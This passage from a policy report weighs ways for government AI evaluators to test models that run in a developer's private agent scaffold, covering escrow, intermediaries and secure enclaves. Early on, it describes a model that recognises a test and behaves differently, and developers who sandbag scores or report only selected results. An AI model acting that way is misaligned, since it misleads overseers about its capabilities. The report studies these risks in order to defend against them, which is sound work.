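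The researchers found the problem without seeing the software, by changing the test conditions. This supports the forensic vendors' argument that running a program can reveal more than reading its code. But the measurements didn't show why the cars behaved differently, and Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

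Outsiders who wanted to examine vehicle software faced section 1201, the same copyright law that worries AI researchers. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption for people modifying their vehicles' software because it feared they would disable pollution controls. The Librarian of Congress granted exemptions for vehicle repair and security research that October.

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to. A dishonest developer could also identify the evaluator's account and give it a weaker model. In either case, even Larkfield's best scaffold would produce a misleadingly low score. AISI could copy the West Virginia researchers by running the same tasks through ordinary customer accounts after a model's release and comparing the results. This wouldn't work for an unreleased model, because the developer controls all access to it. AISI could also vary its tasks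 so that neither the model nor the developer knew exactly what to expect.

Regulators could make Volkswagen explain itself because the company needed their certificates to sell the next year's cars. If CAISI found an unexplained gap between its own tests and the public product, it could ask the developer about the gap, but it has no certificate to withhold. The EU AI Office could demand an answer and fine a developer that lied.

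### Sequoia's voting machines in two states

Sequoia Voting Systems treated the code in its voting machines as a trade secret. Outside researchers sought to examine its machines in California and New Jersey within a period of about a year, and the company's response depended on the powers of the officials backing the researchers.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of the state's electronic voting systems. Bowen could withdraw the approval that companies needed to sell their systems to the counties. Sequoia, Diebold and Hart InterCivic supplied machines, documents and source code. Another company, ES&S, missed the deadline for one of its systems, and Bowen withdrew that system's approval.

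University of California researchers led the review and found serious weaknesses in all three companies' systems within weeks. They published their main findings and used confidential annexes for details that would help an attacker. That August, Bowen withdrew approval for the three systems and restored it on strict conditions. Each polling place could generally have only one Sequoia or Diebold electronic voting machine, mainly for voters with disabilities.

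In February 2008, some Sequoia voting machines in New Jersey's presidential primary printed totals that didn't match. Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing the wrong buttons. Union County officials planned to send a machine to Edward Felten and Andrew Appel, computer scientists at Princeton. In March, Sequoia warned the professors by email that sending them the machine would break the county's licence. The company had hired lawyers to stop any "non-compliant analysis" and would act against publication of reports on how its software behaved. The county dropped the plan.

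Appel got access through a lawsuit that voters had already brought against the state over its machines. The judge ordered the release of machines and source code under a protective order, and Appel's team studied them that summer. Its report, made public in October 2008, found that someone could install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes by replacing a chip.

Sequoia had similar secrets to protect in both states. California could stop it from selling machines there, while Union County had already bought its machines and accepted the licence. An AI evaluator that uses a developer's product under the standard terms is in much the same position as Union County. A government could improve its position by setting conditions before it buys. For example, a department planning a large purchase of Larkfield's products could require the company to lend CAISSI its best scaffold for testing.

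### Market access for AI models

Of the three governments, the EU comes closest to having a product regulator's leverage. Developers don't need its permission to release a model, but Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer might lend the AI Office a scaffold to avoid this, even if it believed the Office had no right to demand one.

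Britain and the United States have no general law requiring approval of AI models. The June 2026 export order showed that the US government can still force a developer to withdraw a model. But an emergency order is a poor substitute for registration, because the developer can't tell beforehand what evidence it must provide. Such an order also lacks the published conditions that protected the government from having to compensate Monsanto for its newest studies.

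A government's leverage also depends on how much a company wants to sell in its market. The Supreme Court observed that Monsanto could keep a pesticide out of the United States if secrecy was worth more than American sales. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Britain has a smaller market, so it would run a greater risk of losing access to models if it were the only country demanding scaffolds. Developers would find it harder to refuse if several countries made the demand together.

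Control over sales may also come too late. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers, and the model could leak or cause harm in that time. American pesticide law partly addresses this problem by requiring permits for many field trials of unregistered products. An AI law that applied only to sales would leave evaluators dependent on voluntary access to internal models, as METR was in early 2026.

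## Ways to test without disclosing the tools

A government that can't keep a model off the market can still make a test easier for the developer to accept. Larkfield might refuse to give AISI a copy of its scaffold but agree to run it on AISI's tasks, or to load it onto a machine that neither side can inspect. These arrangements protect the scaffold to different degrees, and some give the evaluator a score that nobody else can check.

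### Why developers are cautious

Developers worry most about theft, and one well-known leak began with access for outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protections. A scaffold is much smaller than a model and even easier to copy.

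An evaluator can also learn secrets without receiving any files. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gave to possible next words. They also warn that evaluators often want a version of the model without safeguards, which a malicious evaluator could use for a real cyberattack.

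An evaluator who works for several developers could pass knowledge from one to another without meaning to. This is probably the hardest risk to control for scaffolds, because their value often lies in an idea. An engineer who has seen how Larkfield's memory component selects what to keep will still know this when testing a rival's model.

Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage these risks, though developers would need staff to set them up. That seems right for protecting a model that stays on the developer's servers, but less so for protecting ideas that people remember.

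### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match the code's different standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the deployed system | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | System prompt, permissions and available tools | Best practice |
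| AL2 | Also see some internal data and train the model further | Also tool configurations and settings for generating replies | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings | Also how the agent scaffold builds prompts and manages its loop | More innovative processes |

The proposal includes the scaffold's design only at its highest level, AL3, alongside much more sensitive access to the model. AISI doesn't need access to a model's internals to find out whether Larkfield's scaffold captures more flags. Since the proposal treats access and information separately, AISI could ask for AL3 information about the scaffold with only AL1 access to the model. Larkfield could object that AL3 information concerns deployed systems, whereas its scaffold is an internal tool.

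The proposal covers testing time separately. The EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### RUSI's risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google funded the work. In a matrix, they rate how much each kind of access adds to security risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

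For the tools and scaffolding around a model, the matrix marks model theft as not applicable. It rates the risk of bypassing safeguards as medium, and the risk that an attacker keeps access after the test as high, because someone could hide a back door in a tool. The ratings are only indicative and aren't entirely consistent. Another table in the paper lists stolen credentials as a risk of scaffolding, but the matrix marks that risk as not applicable.

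Google's funding is a reason to check whether the paper exaggerates the dangers of outside access. It may understate them for scaffolds, because its matrix covers theft of the model but has no category for theft of the scaffold, which is what Larkfield fears.

The paper considers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excludes government regulators. Its ratings therefore apply better to a contractor such as Irregular than to the EU AI Office, whose officials have a legal duty of secrecy.

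### Open reference scaffolds

The simplest way to protect Larkfield's scaffold is not to use it. Larkfield supplies access to the model, and the evaluator supplies the tasks and a reference scaffold whose code everyone can read, such as one built on the openly licensed Inspect. The evaluator can publish the score, prompts and settings, and any transcripts that don't reveal tasks it wants to use again.

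Google (2026) reported scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash using both open and private scaffolds. It ran the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench in the open Terminus 2 scaffold, and SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of its own Antigravity scaffold. Outsiders can therefore set up the same scaffold only for the Terminal-Bench score.

A reference scaffold may under-elicit the model's capabilities. To help, Larkfield could run its own scaffold and the reference scaffold on the same public tasks and report the difference, or supply a set-up guide like the one OpenAI gave METR. But a small difference on public puzzles might be misleading, as it was with ARTEMIS.

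Institutes would also have to agree on a scaffold. UK AISI reports that members of the international network agree that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but the members haven't settled how.

### The developer's scaffold on hidden tasks

Larkfield could also keep its scaffold and run it on tasks the evaluator supplies. Ideally, the evaluator would host the simulated network and let the scaffold connect to it from Larkfield's servers. Larkfield would see the tasks, while the evaluator would see the commands but not the system prompt. The evaluator would also keep the scorer and count every attempt.

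If Larkfield ran the whole test in private, it could choose which results to report. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study in which a developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to report the worst result instead. Suppose Larkfield's model captures the flag 60% of the time. A set of ten runs will capture three flags or fewer about 5.5% of the time. If Larkfield secretly ran five sets, the chance of getting at least one result that low would be

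1 − (1 − 0.055)^5 ≈ 25%

Letting the evaluator count the attempts prevents this, but it doesn't keep the tasks secret. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say the risk of such leaks is why OpenAI's o3 attempted only the "semi-private" tasks of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not the fully hidden ones.

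An open scaffold has the same problem if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator still has to send the tasks there. The evaluator can use each task only once, which is affordable for small puzzles but expensive for a simulated company network. It also can't safely send a task based on classified intelligence unless the developer has approved computers and cleared staff.

### Reading rooms and escrow

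In a supervised reading room, Larkfield puts its code on an isolated computer, and a few named reviewers study it. They leave with notes, which Larkfield may want to check for secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar method for some sensitive information, in which only part of an audit team is on site, under a strict NDA.

The reviewers could check whether the scaffold contains special instructions for well-known tests. Unlike the expert in *Pickett*, they would also need permission to run the code. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The evaluator might use such a summary to answer a narrow question about the memory component, but would need a way to check it, especially if Larkfield supplied the model that wrote it.

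In escrow, a neutral custodian holds a sealed copy of the scaffold and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers often use escrow in case a supplier goes out of business. Larkfield could deposit the exact package used in the test and let a second team run it if another institute disputed the score. This would avoid the problem with contracts that make the evaluator delete everything afterwards.

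Escrow fails if Larkfield withdraws the model, so Larkfield should promise to keep it available for a fixed period. The custodian should also run the package when it arrives, in case the deposit is incomplete.

### Cleared intermediaries

An independent organisation could take the scaffold from Larkfield and the tasks from the government, run the test, and report the result. Neither side would see the other's secrets, but the organisation's staff would see both. Staff with security clearances could use tasks based on real intrusions.

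The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, did something similar when it tested a Google model in 2026. MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, supplied unreleased prompts, and AVERI's staff judged the model's replies.

An intermediary that works for many developers is an attractive target for thieves, and its staff could carry ideas between clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. The intermediary's ownership can also change, as Scale AI's did. The government would have to trust a score that it couldn't reproduce, but it could check the intermediary's work by having it run a few tasks on a public model that government staff had already tested.

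### How an enclave run works

A secure enclave lets the two sides combine their secrets without showing them to an intermediary's staff. It is protected hardware that runs a computation while keeping each party's inputs hidden from the others. Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure, which Larkfield and AISI might adapt to the network test as follows:

1. Larkfield prepares its model and scaffold, and AISI prepares its simulated network and scorer.
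2. One side rents and starts the enclave. The host's only special power is to turn it off, so AISI should host the enclave in case Larkfield wants to stop a test that is going badly.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation, which is signed proof of the software it is running, and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side supplies a mock version of its material, so that the other can get its own code working. EleutherAI describes an earlier project in which an outside evaluator learned from mock data before analysing private training data.
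5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts hidden, and approves the run. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it. They then shut the enclave down.

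Attestation relies on a secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip signs messages with this secret, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application, and the chip then signs the hashes.

AISI sends a random number with its request, and the signed attestation must include that number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. AISI then compares the hashes in the attestation with those it gets by building the software itself from public source code, and sends its tasks only if the hashes match. Once the tasks arrive, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the tasks.

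The cloud company and the chip maker could still defeat these protections by working together, but other faults are more likely. The security company Trail of Bits audited a system that processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves and found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

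Trail of Bits' first lesson is never to trust data that the hashes don't cover. If Larkfield's scaffold downloaded its system prompt after the attestation, AISI would have no proof of which prompt the scaffold used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that addresses this with a public attestation policy, which lists the approved versions of the system prompt as well as the model.

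Attestation also doesn't prove that the software works well. If Larkfield's scaffold cut off long replies, the attestation would correctly identify the faulty version.

### What the pilots showed

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried an enclave in 2024, using OpenMined's free PySyft software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and complete a joint test, but it involved no real secrets, and the researcher could see the model's design.

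In August 2026, Google announced a test using real confidential material, in which AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each put private prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's replies either.

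The technical paper by Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or OpenMined, gives a more cautious account. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with open components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system builds, because the build process used private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

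Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and helped verify the result. An evaluator worried that Google might read its prompts would have had to trust Google in all three roles. Using another cloud company and an independent verifier would make the guarantee much stronger. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia checked the attestation.

Both pilots tested how a model answered prompts, and neither used an agent scaffold. A scaffold would be harder to approve because it sends commands to other programs, and the approved list is meant to stop hidden code from sending data out. The parties could also put the simulated network inside the enclave, but the pilots didn't test this.

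CAISI signed its CRADA with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluating AI when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential. The partners will use PySyft and later software, and the findings should inform voluntary standards and best practices. NIST mentions measuring how much AI improves workers' productivity, but not scaffolds or hacking tests. The agreement may give CAISI better methods, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use them.

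### Cost, scale and coordination

Enclaves add little overhead when a model is run normally. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by the think tank Pour Demain on a platform from Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. With GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, the overhead was about 7% in normal use and 33% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity.

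The difference arises because the enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. Normally the processor can start a long series of operations with one instruction, but the recording tool made it send a separate instruction for each operation. An evaluator that only wants to run a scaffold could avoid most of this overhead.

Model size is a bigger problem. The GLM-5.1 test used eight graphics chips, and Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of connected enclaves. The timing of messages between chips in such a cluster might reveal secrets about the model even if the messages were encrypted.

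Coordination may be harder still. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time. These requirements suit a fixed list of questions better than elicitation, where testers repeatedly change a prompt or tool and try again. If both sides had to review every change, AISI could easily use up its two weeks before it found the model's best performance.

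### What leaves the enclave

An enclave can't protect a secret that the agreed result reveals. A score out of ten is fairly safe. It has only 11 possible values, so it can carry at most

log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits

of information. A two-page system prompt of 1,000 words contains perhaps 6,000 bits, at a rough estimate of one bit per character. Even if a dishonest evaluator designed its scorer to smuggle out the prompt, it would need well over a thousand tests.

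The transcript of a single test could reveal the whole prompt, so Larkfield would prefer to release only the score. But AISI needs transcripts to see whether the model cheated or the scaffold failed. They could agree to release the commands without the prompt, or to run a program inside the enclave to look for cheating. That program might raise false alarms, as METR's automated monitor did, and nobody outside could correct them.

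Suppose the enclave works as intended and reports six flags in ten runs. AISI can publish the score with the signed hashes, and anyone can confirm which package produced it. But a university team couldn't repeat the test on its own, because it has neither the scaffold nor the simulated network and can't recover them from a hash. Nobody can repeat the test without Larkfield's agreement. If Larkfield and AISI do agree to another run, the hashes will show whether it used the same package.

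### The five arrangements compared

These ratings assume that the developer keeps its promises and that the model remains available.

| Arrangement | Reproduction | Publication | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reference scaffold | Good. Any team can run the same code, though it also needs the tasks. | Good. The prompts and code contain no developer's secrets. | Good. Published code needs no NDA and usually no export licence. |
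| Developer's scaffold on hidden tasks | Partial. The evaluator can ask for another run, but the developer controls the version. | Partial. The evaluator can show the score and perhaps the commands, but not the prompt. | Partial. A foreign institute can send its own tasks if the developer and its government allow access. |
| Reading room or escrow | Poor with a reading room alone. Partial with escrow, which can give a second team the same copy. | Partial. Reviewers can publish general findings but not the code. | Poor. Foreign reviewers need permission, and showing them source code can count as an export. |
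| Cleared intermediary | Partial. The intermediary can repeat the test while it keeps the scaffold, but others can't. | Partial. It can publish a score and an independent account, within its NDAs. | Partial. Several governments can use one intermediary without receiving the scaffold, but its own government may restrict what it shares. |
| Secure enclave | Partial for the parties, who can confirm that they are using the same package. Poor for outsiders, who can't run it. | Partial. The parties can publish the score and proof of which package ran, but a transcript may reveal the prompt. | Partial. A foreign institute can take part remotely, but loading the scaffold onto a machine abroad may need an export licence. |
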